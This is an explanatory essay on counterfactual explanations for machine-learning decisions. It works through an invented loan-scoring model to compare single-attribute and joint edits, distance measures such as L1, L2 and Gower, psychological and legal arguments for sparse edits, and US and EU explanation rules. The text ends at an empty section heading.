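# Why counterfactual explanations keep edits small and change one attribute, and what this costs people who want to act on them

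## What a counterfactual explanation is and how it is judged

A counterfactual explanation states how an input would have to differ for a model to give a specified different output. In the standard example, a bank's model rejects a loan application and the applicant wants to know why. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling her that her income was £30,000 and that she would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. She can use this explanation without knowing how the model works, which is convenient because a modern model can have millions of parameters and the bank may not want to disclose them.

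The proposal came out of a legal debate over whether European data protection law entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions, but the underlying idea is older. Philosophers, including David Lewis, had analyzed "what if" statements by considering the closest possible world in which the "if" part is true. In machine learning, David Martens and Foster Provost had already looked for words whose removal from a web page would change how a classifier labeled it. After 2017 the approach quickly became its own field, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) reviewed 39 papers with algorithms for producing such explanations.

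Wachter and colleagues formally define a counterfactual explanation as a statement with two parts. The first is that the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values. The second is that if those variables had had other values, and "all other variables had remained constant," the model would have returned a different, specified score.

The clause about the other variables makes the statement easy to check, because anyone who can run the model can enter the edited figures, leave the rest alone and look at the output. The clause also limits the statement to the model. Incomes seldom rise without anything else changing, and the definition doesn't cover what would happen to a real person's finances. The paper compares this to someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. It may be true that the trust would vanish if the birthday were different, but that is a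 fact about the believer and doesn't show whether Capricorns deserve trust.

### A loan model

A small invented model makes the rest easier to follow. Suppose a bank computes

Score = 0.05 × income (in $1,000s) − 0.10 × debt (in $1,000s) + 0.5 × years in current job − 4

and approves every application that scores 0 or above. Income, debt and years in the job are the model's attributes. (Much of the literature calls them features.) The applicant has an income of $40,000, a debt of $10,000 and two years in her job, so her score is 2 − 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, and the bank turns her down. Real credit models are larger, but the form is a common one: Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, study classifiers that likewise approve whenever a weighted sum of attributes reaches zero.

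She is two points short of the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the output switches from rejection to approval. She would gain one point by earning $20,000 more, owing $10,000 less, or staying in her job two more years. From these rates, we can calculate how much she would need to change one attribute, or several together, to be approved.

| Edit | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Result |
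|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $10,000 | 2 | −2 | Rejected |
| Income alone | $80,000 | $10,000 | 2 | 0 | Approved |
| Years alone | $40,000 | $10,000 | 6 | 0 | Approved |
| Debt alone | $40,000 | $0 | 2 | −1 | Rejected |
| All three | $50,000 | $5,000 | 4 | 0 | Approved |

If only one attribute changes, her income must double to $80,000 or her years must rise to six. Paying off all her debt adds only one point, which leaves her at −1. The joint edit adds half a point from income, half a point from debt and a full point from two more years.

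An explanation that may change only one attribute can leave out others that affected the decision. Her debt lowers her score by a full point, half of the shortfall, but a list of all the single-attribute edits that work would not include it, because changing the debt alone fails. Wachter and colleagues similarly warn that a counterfactual that leaves race or another legally protected attribute unchanged is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant to the decision.

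### The criteria

An edit is the full set of differences between the original input and the counterfactual one. Researchers judge edits by a fairly stable set of criteria, of which validity comes first. An edit is valid if it gets the desired output from the model, so of the four edits in the table, only the debt edit is invalid. When the output is a number rather than a class, *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for counterfactual methods, measures validity by how far the model's prediction is from the target.

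Methods do not always find a valid edit. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) ran a widely available method on three datasets. It produced valid counterfactuals for fewer than half of the test cases in each dataset.

Two criteria concern the size of the edit. Proximity is how close the edited input is to the original under a chosen distance measure, and sparsity is how few attributes the edit changes. Liedeker and colleagues, like many others, report sparsity as the number of changed attributes, which can be confusing because a lower number then means a sparser edit.

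A related term, minimality, means that the edit is no larger than necessary. In an example from Verma and colleagues, an applicant called Alice needs another $10,000 of income to get a loan. A $50,000 raise would also get her the loan, but it would not be minimal. Whether an edit is minimal depends on how its size is measured. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) use "minimality" only for the smallest number of changes and "similarity" for the smallest distance, while other writers use "minimal" for both.

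An edited input is plausible if it resembles cases that occur in the data or in the world. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, give the implausible example of advice to wait until the age of 140 for a loan. No single formula captures plausibility, so researchers approximate it. Liedeker and colleagues use the average distance from the edited input to its five nearest neighbors in the training data, and *CEL* uses the likelihood of the edited input under a statistical model of the data.

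Actionability is whether the person could make the changes that the edit describes. It is easily confused with plausibility. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference with a doctoral student from the Middle East who cannot get a US visa to attend a conference. Students with the same field and academic record but another birthplace do get visas, so the edited profile is plausible, but the student cannot change their birthplace. An edit can also be actionable but implausible, as when steps within a person's power lead to a profile so unusual that the model has little basis for classifying it. To score actionability, a designer must first specify which changes count as possible. One measure in *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, is the share of counterfactuals that satisfy all of those constraints.

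Recourse is a person's ability to obtain a better decision by changing things within their power. Unlike the other criteria, which describe an edit, it describes a person's situation in front of a particular model, so a bad explanation doesn't show whether the person has recourse. If a method returns an edit that requires an applicant to be younger, another edit that she could carry out may still exist. Ustun and colleagues built tools that settle this question for linear models by either finding the easiest possible action or proving that there is none. There can be no such action even when there are many counterfactuals. Amgoud and Cooper observe that no counterfactual may remain once edits are limited to actionable attributes.

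Scoring well on these criteria does not mean that people will find an explanation good. Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, for instance on whether the explanation was understandable and satisfying, and compared the ratings with seven automatic metrics. Over the whole set, six of the seven metrics, including sparsity and proximity, had almost no correlation with the combined rating. Participants preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but for obesity they gave better ratings to edits that covered more of the attributes that weighed most in the model's prediction. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, so weaker ones may exist, but its results do not support treating sparsity as a general measure of quality.

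### The search for the nearest counterfactual

Most methods start from the same problem. Let x be the original input, f the model, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. The task is to find the x′ that solves

minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′.

The counterfactual is the input nearest to the original among all inputs for which the model gives the desired output. Wachter and colleagues combine these two requirements in one quantity, λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The squared term penalizes missing the desired output, and the distance term penalizes straying from the original input. They minimize the sum for a given weight λ, then raise λ and minimize again, until the model's output is close enough to the desired one. The search can get stuck at a point that is better than those around it but not the best overall, so they run it from several random starting points and keep the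 best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

The algorithm by Brughmans and colleagues finds the nearest real case in the training data that the model correctly places in a different class. It then copies values from that case into the original input, one attribute at a time, until the model's output changes. The search always ends with a valid counterfactual, because in the worst case it copies every value that differs and reproduces the real case.

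The basic problem contains only validity and distance, and designers add the other criteria to it. Verma and colleagues describe the usual additions: restricting the search to attributes that the person can change, penalizing the number of attributes changed, and penalizing distance from the training data. These criteria can conflict. The smallest edit that crosses the decision boundary may produce a combination of values that no real applicant has, in which case reaching a realistic combination takes a larger edit. In tests on 40 datasets, Brughmans and colleagues found a trade-off between plausibility and proximity or sparsity. A designer who asks for the smallest possible edit is therefore often giving up some realism.

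### Small edits and single-attribute edits

Designers tend to ask for edits that are both small and limited to one attribute, but these are separate requirements. Brughmans and colleagues point out that a $200 raise and a $10,000 raise are equally sparse, because each changes only income. Conversely, altering a great many pixels of a photograph so slightly that a viewer barely notices can make an image classifier give it a different label. Wachter and colleagues regard such alterations as counterfactuals under another name. They are very close to the original but not sparse.

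Both kinds of edit appear in the loan table. Raising income alone is as sparse as an edit can be, but it requires the applicant to double her pay. The joint edit changes every attribute in the model and requires a raise of only $10,000, a quarter as much, but she must also repay $5,000 of debt, and it takes two years. Whether the joint edit is smaller overall depends on how many dollars count as much as a year, and the choice of distance sets that rate.

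Amgoud and Cooper find the same division among existing methods. Some minimize the set of attributes to be changed, and others allow changes to many attributes as long as the total shift stays small. When Brughmans and colleagues optimized once for sparsity and once for proximity, they frequently got the same explanation. That result may not hold for other algorithms or datasets, and the loan table shows how much the two kinds of explanation can differ even in a model with three attributes.

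### Explaining a decision and guiding action

Wachter and colleagues list three things a person might want from an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better one. The first two concern a decision the bank has already made, but getting a better decision depends on what the applicant does next, and that requires information the model does not contain.

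In their survey, Karimi and colleagues express the difference as two questions: what profile would have led to the loan, and what actions would have led the applicant to that profile. The model alone is enough to answer the first. Answering the second also requires knowing how the attributes affect each other in life, and the survey treats it as a separate problem of finding, among the actions the person can take, the one that requires the least effort and would lead the model to approve her. The resulting profile need not be the nearest counterfactual. Most methods still look for the nearest profile because doing so requires fewer assumptions. A companion paper, *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020), describes the result as telling people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there."

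An edit can be useful as an explanation but useless as advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. For some Black students, the edit that raised the prediction to the average included changing their race to white. The students can't act on this, but it shows that the prediction depends on race, which may give them grounds to challenge it.

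The loan applicant faces a milder version of the same problem. The edit that raises her income to $80,000 changes only that attribute and shows how much income would have outweighed everything else, but few people can double their pay to get a loan. The joint edit may be a more realistic plan, though it tells her less about how any one attribute affected her application. Ustun and colleagues state that the actions they compute do not reflect the main reasons for a prediction. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her may therefore need a different edit from one who wants the bank to accept her next time.

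## Decide what the explanation is for, and whether the reasons for a small single change apply

Designers have five main arguments for keeping an edit small and limiting it to one attribute. Three come from the philosophy of counterfactuals, the logic of experiments and the psychology of explanation. The two practical arguments are that a short explanation reveals little about the model and that a small change is supposed to be easy to make. How strong each argument is depends on whether the person wants to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one.

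### The closest possible world

On Lewis's account, "if she had struck the match, it would have lit" is true if the match lights in the closest possible world where she strikes it, the one that otherwise differs least from ours. Wachter and colleagues use this idea of closeness when they search for the nearest counterfactual.

Lewis, however, starts from an "if" and asks what would follow, whereas a search for counterfactuals starts from a result, such as approval, and looks for the closest input that produces it. By Lewis's test, "with an income of $80,000 you would have been approved" is true of the loan model. The statement is also true with an income of $200,000, and nothing in his theory makes the first version a better explanation than the second. The reason to prefer $80,000 is that the applicant learns how much would have been enough.

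Closeness also requires a measure of distance, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers have never agreed on one. As the loan table showed, closeness doesn't necessarily favor changing a single attribute. Wachter and colleagues don't insist on the closest world either. They suggest that several counterfactuals will often be more informative than one, and that an explanation might combine a change in income with a change in career to keep the imagined world realistic. They do favor edits that change few variables, but the reason is that people find them easier to understand, not that they are closer.

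### Changing one thing at a time

A gardener who wants to know whether a fertilizer works changes the fertilizer and keeps the water and light the same. If everything changed at once, the gardener couldn't tell which change mattered.

*Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) gives an example that shows why changing one attribute makes an explanation more useful. An app predicts that a man is over the alcohol limit for driving. He weighs 80 kg and has drunk six units in an hour on an empty stomach. One counterfactual changes only the time, from an hour to an hour and a half, and puts him under the limit. Another describes a woman who is under the limit after drinking 6.5 units over three hours after a full meal. He can't tell from this second comparison which of the four differences helped, and the extra half unit can only have raised her alcohol level.

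In this example, changing one attribute is enough to change the result. To see what happens in other cases, suppose a bank drops its scoring formula and checks only two conditions, an income of at least $50,000 and a debt of at most $5,000. Under a "both" rule it approves people who meet both conditions, and under an "either" rule it approves people who meet at least one. The applicant from the loan model, with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $10,000, meets neither condition.

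| Edit | "Both" rule | "Either" rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rejected | Rejected |
| Income to $50,000 | Rejected | Approved |
| Debt to $5,000 | Rejected | Approved |
| Income to $50,000 and debt to $5,000 | Approved | Approved |

Under the "both" rule, no single edit reverses the rejection. Someone who tested income and debt separately would be rejected each time and might conclude that neither mattered, although the decision depends only on those two. A method limited to changing one attribute would find no explanation.

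Under the "either" rule, each single edit is enough to change the decision, but an explanation that gives only one leaves out the other option. An applicant who is told only about her income might spend a year looking for better-paid work when she could have repaid $5,000 instead.

The original loan model is easier to study this way, because each attribute adds to or subtracts from the score independently of the others. Changing only the debt shows how much the debt counts, although it does not get her the loan. The experimenter's argument is therefore a reason to change attributes one at a time and watch the score, but not to require that one change reverse the decision.

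### What one explanation can convey

Even when a single edit works, an applicant can't tell from it which rule the bank uses. Under the "either" rule, the bank can truthfully tell the applicant that it would have approved her with a debt of $5,000. Under the "both" rule, it can truthfully say the same to a man who earns $60,000 and owes $10,000. The low debt would be enough for her whatever happened to her income, but repaying his debt would no longer get him approved if he moved to a job that paid $45,000 in the meantime.

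Amgoud and Cooper's classification captures this difference. They define nine properties one might want a method to have, prove which combinations are possible, and arrive at five types of counterfactual, divided mainly into necessary and sufficient reasons. A necessary reason is something in the present case without which the decision would have been different, and a sufficient reason is something absent from the case that would have changed the decision. Each kind can be global, covering every case that gets a certain decision, or local, covering one case.

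Local sufficient reasons come in two strengths, which is why there is a fifth type. A "sceptical" reason changes the decision whatever values the other attributes take, as the low debt does under the "either" rule. A "credulous" reason changes the decision for this person if everything else stays the same, as the low debt does for the man under the "both" rule.

Nearly all existing methods, whether they minimize distance or the number of changed attributes, guarantee only credulous reasons, the least demanding of the five types. This limitation is partly unavoidable, since one of the paper's impossibility theorems shows that no method can give everyone an explanation that consists only of new values and ensures a different decision regardless of the other attributes.

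Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons, where they exist, suit people better because they are short. In their example, a program recommends the beach on all hot days and only on hot days, so "if it had not been hot" covers every other temperature. They infer this advantage from earlier research on people's preference for concise explanations and do not test it on users. Necessary reasons also often don't exist. The applicant in the loan model has none, because an income one dollar higher is a different income and the bank would still reject her.

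### People's liking for few causes

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews what the social sciences can teach designers of AI systems about explanation, including research on simplicity. Paul Thagard had argued that, other things being equal, an explanation is better if it cites fewer causes and accounts for more events. Read and Marcus-Newhall tested this with stories such as one about Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and is nauseous. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis and picked up a stomach virus.

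Tania Lombrozo objected that the participants weren't told how common these conditions were, so they may have chosen the pregnancy because one condition is usually more likely than three at once. When she supplied the frequencies in her experiments, people still leaned toward the single cause, though less strongly. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) reports that her participants switched to the complex explanation only when it was at least ten times as probable.

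Those experiments used invented alien diseases. When Zemla and colleagues asked real questions, such as why China's population had not fallen after 35 years of a one-child policy, people preferred answers with more causes. Lim and Oppenheimer suggest that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. In the first of their four studies, 286 people read descriptions of successes and failures that gave either one relevant detail or three. They rated how complex a satisfying explanation would be on a nine-point scale, averaging 4.95 for descriptions with one detail and 5.59 for those with three. The difference is modest, but it goes against a general preference for simple explanations. A loan decision based on several figures may need an explanation that mentions more than one of them.

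The result about Cheryl is also hard to apply to the bank. Anyone explaining her symptoms has to guess their cause, and simplicity may be a sensible guide when guessing. The bank doesn't have to guess, because it can run its model and see what the output depends on. The pregnancy was also attractive partly because it explained all three symptoms, while a single-attribute edit leaves out part of what counted against the applicant.

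An experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, which Miller also describes, comes closer to the bank's situation. They gave users of a song recommender explanations that varied in accuracy and in how many of the underlying causes they covered. Covering more causes improved users' understanding more than accuracy did. Users liked accurate but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when they got them. A valid single-attribute edit is often accurate but incomplete in the same way. The comparison is only suggestive, because these were not counterfactual explanations. Kulesza and colleagues also warned designers not to overwhelm people.

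Keane and Smyth count a counterfactual as good if it changes one or two attributes and bad if it changes more. Other researchers usually justify this preference for few changes, or sparsity, by the limits of working memory, but Wachter and colleagues cite an estimate of around seven items, which would allow far more than two changes. Keane and Smyth rely instead on research into how people learn categories. People who are learning to sort unfamiliar items prefer examples that differ in a single feature, because such examples make the task easier.

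The finding does not apply to people who know how the features depend on one another, and many loan applicants know that pay tends to rise with time in a job. An applicant with one rejection letter is also not trying to learn a category from a series of examples. Keane and Smyth acknowledge that nobody in explainable AI research had specifically tested the psychological argument for sparsity. Since then, the ratings of mushroom and obesity explanations described earlier have provided mixed evidence.

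Keane and Smyth also checked how often real cases meet their limit. In 20 public datasets, they paired cases that had different outcomes and counted the attributes on which the two differed. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1 percent of the pairs differed in only one or two attributes. In the two credit datasets, 99.9 percent differed in more than four. They counted any numerical gap as a difference, but such close pairs generally remained very rare when they ignored gaps of up to 1 percent.

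A designer who enforces the limit must therefore usually invent an applicant. Keane and Smyth do this by finding a known pair of cases that differ in at most two attributes and making the same kind of change to the new case. The method keeps the invented case close to real data, but it also shows that datasets rarely contain sparse counterfactuals.

### Giving away little about the model

A bank may want to keep its model secret from competitors and from applicants who would manipulate their figures. Wachter and colleagues say counterfactuals have the advantage of containing only the minimal information capable of altering a decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists the same advantage as one reason businesses are interested in them.

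The loan model shows that this concern is real. In the earlier table, the edit to the applicant's income, the edit to her years in the job and the joint edit each take her exactly to the decision boundary. Someone who knew that the bank used a weighted sum of income, debt and years could use these three edits to work out that $1,000 of debt counts twice as much as $1,000 of income, and that a year in the job counts ten times as much. They could then predict every decision the bank would make. A more complicated model would take many more explanations to reconstruct, but Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist any tool that lets applicants explore freely.

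This is an argument for giving few explanations, and it has little to do with how many attributes each one changes. The joint edit and the income edit each reveal one point on the boundary. The joint edit also reveals two more of the attributes that the bank uses, but if the bank asks for those figures on its application form, it has already revealed that they may matter.

Secrecy also serves the bank more than the applicant. Wachter and colleagues concede that a single counterfactual may point to something the applicant can't change, even though she could have changed something else. Barocas and colleagues add that whoever chooses what to disclose gains power over the person who depends on the disclosure. A lender, for instance, has to decide which interest rate the counterfactual loan would carry, and could choose the most profitable one.

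### Less change and less effort

Advice based on the nearest counterfactual assumes that an edit that is small for the model is also easy for the person. Barocas and colleagues trace this assumption to how methods compare attributes. Income and years in a job have no common unit, so a method typically scales each by how much it varies in the training data. A year in the job might count the same as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The two lenders could then recommend different edits to the same person, although neither figure reflects how hard it would be for her to get a raise or wait another year.

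The time and effort a change takes also depend on her circumstances. Suppose she could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in her job for six more months. If getting the raise would take six months of grueling work, she might as well wait. If she needs the money now and has a better-paying job offer, income is the useful attribute to mention.

This is one of four hidden assumptions in the paper. Another is that a change in an attribute corresponds to an action. To earn more, people have to change jobs, ask for a raise or work longer hours, and each of these can affect other attributes. Suppose the applicant in the loan model is told that she needs an income of $80,000 and finds a new employer who pays it. Her years in the job fall to zero, her score is 4 − 1 + 0 − 4 = −1, and the bank rejects her again. If she had stayed for two more years and got a raise to $60,000, her score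 would have been 3 − 1 + 2 − 4 = 0. She would have needed only half the raise, but she couldn't tell from the explanation that her years in the job counted.

Explanations also tend to leave out how a change would affect the rest of a person's life. Staying in a job to build up years of employment may mean turning down one with better health insurance, while a higher income is useful for much more than getting a loan.

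The fourth assumption is about the model. Advice works best if the model stays the same, moving in the recommended direction always helps, and the only possible results are yes and no. But lenders retrain their models. A model may favor people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone who overshoots the target does worse. An applicant who follows the advice may also qualify only for a loan at an interest rate she would never accept.

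A lender could give better advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting that information would invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because explanations are supposed to give people more control over their lives. They recommend that lenders at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty for lenders to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

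### Understanding, contesting and changing a decision

The case for restricting an explanation to one small change is strongest when someone wants to understand a decision. A single-attribute edit is easy to take in and isolates one thing the output depends on. To avoid misleading the person, the designer can add whether other single edits would have worked and whether any attribute counted heavily even though changing it alone would not have reversed the decision. The loan applicant's explanation would then mention her debt.

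Someone who wants to contest a decision can use single edits as tests. Wachter and colleagues note that counterfactuals can help people check their data for errors, and they consider it sensible to treat such errors as independent of one another. If the bank had recorded two years in the job instead of the true six, correcting that entry alone would get the applicant approved, and she would have a strong complaint. Changing only a person's recorded race would test directly whether a decision depends on race, as the law students' predicted grades did.

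But a search for the nearest or easiest change may not return the edit that best supports a complaint. Barocas and colleagues warn that a method that favors attributes people can easily change may hide that a decision depended on race, and may leave people believing that the result was within their control. The attributes that are hardest to change may be the most important to disclose to someone contesting a decision. A designer who wants explanations to support complaints should therefore choose which attributes to test by their relevance to a complaint, not by distance.

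Lewis's theory, the logic of experiments and the bank's interest in secrecy have no bearing on what an applicant can do to get a better decision next time. A short explanation may be easier to remember, but that is of little use if she can't act on it. Of the five arguments, only the assumption about effort concerns action directly, and it is the weakest. An edit meant as advice should be as easy as possible for the applicant to carry out, however many attributes it changes.

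### What the law asks for

None of the main legal duties to explain in the United States and the European Union requires a single-attribute edit, or even a counterfactual.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must disclose its principal reasons. The official interpretation of this rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number but advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must include every principal reason, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. An applicant can therefore receive a complete notice without learning what would have changed the result, or even finding anything in it that she could act on.

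The interpretation permits various methods for choosing the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Suppose that in the loan model those people average 2.5 points for income, −0.2 for debt and 1.7 for years in the job. The applicant scores 2, −1 and 1, so she falls short by 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7. Debt is her largest shortfall and would head the list, although it is the only attribute that can't get her the loan by itself. If a lender disclosed only a single-attribute edit that works, it would leave out debt and could break the rule.

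European law has changed since counterfactual explanations became popular. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR does give people "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions about them. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and what it disclosed suggested that her credit was good.

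The court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that lets her understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. For profiling of this kind, the court added that the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, but the court offered it as one possibility and did not limit how many attributes may vary. It also said that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view and contest the decision, so advice on how to do better next time is not its main aim.

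The ruling also weakens the argument from secrecy. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret can't decide the matter for itself. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must give the information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These "main elements" are closer to the American principal reasons than to a nearest counterfactual, and the article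 does not mention edits.

The Act originally made Article 86 applicable from August 2, 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation has since postponed the main compliance deadline for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. It is less clear whether the right to an explanation was postponed too, because Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the high-risk requirements. Anyone who wants to rely on that right before December 2027 should check the amended Article 113, which sets the dates of application.

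## Choose how to measure the size of an edit

Which edit is smallest depends on how the designer measures size. The applicant in the loan model can reach approval by doubling her income, by staying in her job for four more years, or by changing her income, debt and years in the job together. To rank these edits, the designer has to decide how many dollars count as much as a year and how to combine changes to several attributes. The way changes are combined largely determines whether the smallest edit changes only one attribute.

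### Putting dollars and years on one scale

The simplest way to measure an edit is to add up the raw changes. With money in thousands of dollars and time in years, the income edit has a size of 40, the joint edit 10 + 5 + 2 = 17, and the years edit 4, so the years edit is the smallest. If the bank recorded time in months, the years edit would have a size of 48 and the joint edit 10 + 5 + 24 = 39, so the joint edit would be the smallest, even though the applicant and the model would be the same.

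Dividing each change by a typical spread of the same attribute solves this problem, because the units cancel. Wachter and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD). To find it, one takes the median of the attribute, works out how far each person is from that median, and takes the median of those distances:

MADₖ = median of |Xₖ − median(Xₖ)| over all people in the data

Suppose five applicants earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $900,000. The median is $40,000, and the distances from it are $20,000, $10,000, $0, $10,000 and $860,000, so the MAD is $10,000. It would still be $10,000 if the highest earner made only $60,000. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) mentions the range as an alternative scale to the MAD. With the same change in income, the range would fall from $880,000 to $40,000. If the designer scales by range, one unusual person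 can therefore change the measured size of everyone's edits.

Suppose the MADs in the loan model are $10,000 for income, $5,000 for debt and two years for time in the job. Changing any one of these attributes by its MAD then counts as one unit of change. These units don't measure how hard a change is for this applicant, although some methods do weight attributes by how much effort a person feels each change would take.

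### Four common distances

Once the attributes have a common scale, the designer has to combine the changes. In the formulas below, xₖ is the original value of attribute k, x′ₖ is the edited value, sₖ is a scale such as the MAD or the standard deviation, and p is the number of attributes.

- L0 = the number of attributes for which x′ₖ differs from xₖ
- L1 with MAD = Σ |x′ₖ − xₖ| / MADₖ
- L2 = √( Σ ((x′ₖ − xₖ) / sₖ)² )
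- Gower's distance = (1/p) × Σ |x′ₖ − xₖ| / (maxₖ − minₖ)

L0, the number of attributes changed, is the usual measure of sparsity. It ignores how far each attribute moves. This also makes it awkward to minimize, because a slight adjustment to an edit usually leaves the count the same and gives the search no direction to follow. L1, or Manhattan distance, adds up the scaled changes. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, found that researchers had explored L1 more than any other distance. L2, or Euclidean distance, is ordinary straight-line distance. It squares each change before adding, so one large change counts for more than several small ones with the same total. Gower's distance divides each change by the attribute's range, then averages the results.

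The distances also differ in how they handle categories, such as whether an applicant rents or owns a home. L0 counts a switch from renting to owning as one change, like any other. L1 and L2 require numbers, so a designer might code renting as 0 and owning as 1. But if more than half of the applicants rent, the MAD of this attribute is 0, and the formula divides by zero.

A common solution is to measure changes to categories separately from changes to numbers. *CERTIFAI* (2019), a method for generating counterfactuals, by default uses L1 distance for numbers and simple matching for categories, which adds 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it changes. It weights each part by the share of attributes of that kind. Gower's distance uses a similar rule for categories, but replaces ordered ones, such as levels of education, with their ranks. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*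 (2025) gives a general and a simplified version of Gower's formula. The general version as printed yields similarity, so the result has to be subtracted from 1 to get a distance.

Under Gower's distance, changing a category adds as much distance as moving a number across its entire range. If incomes in the data run from $20,000 to $520,000, becoming a homeowner counts as much as a raise of $500,000. A search that minimizes this distance therefore tends to keep categories unchanged, even when a person could change them fairly easily.

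The next table shows all four distances for the loan model. L1 and L2 use the MADs above, and Gower's distance uses ranges of $500,000 for income, $100,000 for debt and 40 years for time in the job. The last row is the smallest edit under L2.

| Edit | L0 | L1 | L2 | Gower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income +$40,000 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.027 |
| Years +4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.033 |
| Income +$10,000, debt −$5,000, years +2 | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 0.040 |
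| Income +$6,670, debt −$3,330, years +2.67 | 3 | 2.67 | 1.63 | 0.038 |

The two single-attribute edits are the same size under L0. Waiting four years is the smallest edit under L1, and a mixture of all three changes is the smallest under L2. Doubling her income is the smallest under Gower's distance, because a few very high earners widen the income range, so each extra dollar adds little to the distance.

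### Why L1 puts the whole change on one attribute

The L1 result follows from how many points each attribute adds to the score per MAD of change. One MAD of income adds 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 points, one MAD of debt repayment adds 5 × 0.10 = 0.5, and one MAD of years adds 2 × 0.5 = 1. The applicant needs 2 points.

Under L1, each MAD of change adds the same amount to the size of the edit, whichever attribute changes and however far it has already moved. The smallest edit that gains 2 points therefore changes only years, by 2 MADs. Each MAD of change in income or debt would gain half as much as a MAD of change in years.

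The argument holds for any linear model when edits are unrestricted. Let m be the number of points a person needs and g the most points any attribute can add per MAD of change. An edit of L1 size D adds at most D × g points, so a valid edit must have size at least m / g. If one attribute adds the most points per MAD, only an edit that changes it alone reaches this minimum. If two attributes tie, any split of the change between them also reaches it, so L1 gives no reason to choose just one.

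L2 works differently because its cost grows with the square of each change. The first small step in any attribute is almost free, and further steps in the same attribute cost more and more, so it pays to use every attribute that helps. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, give the smallest L2 edit for a linear score as

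(m / ‖w‖²) × w,

where w is the list of weights and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. With weights per MAD of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the sum of squares is 1.5, and 2 / 1.5 is 1.33. The edit is therefore 0.67 MADs of income, 0.67 of debt and 1.33 of years, which gives the last row of the table. Its length is 1.63, compared with 2 for years alone.

A single-attribute explanation from an L1 search therefore depends partly on the designer's choice of distance. It doesn't show that her short time in the job was the main reason for the rejection. Debt was her largest shortfall compared with applicants who only just passed. The explanation also depends on the other applicants in the data. If the MAD of applicants' incomes were $30,000, one MAD of income would add 1.5 points, and the smallest L1 edit would be to double her income, with a size of 40 / 30 = 1.33.

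A limit on how far one attribute can change may mean that the smallest edit has to change a second. If the applicant can wait no more than three years, waiting that long gains her 1.5 points and adds 1.5 MADs to the size of the edit. The remaining half point requires a change of one MAD in income or debt, so the smallest edit changes two attributes and has a size of 2.5.

In nonlinear models, L1 encourages sparse edits but doesn't guarantee them. Wachter and colleagues trained a network on eight variables to predict diabetes risk in women of Pima heritage, then used L1 with MADs to find edits that would bring a woman's risk score to about 0.5. Of the three explanations they print, two change only insulin, and the third changes insulin and blood glucose. A designer who needs a firm limit has to add one, and some algorithms do this by capping the number of changes.

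### The law school experiment

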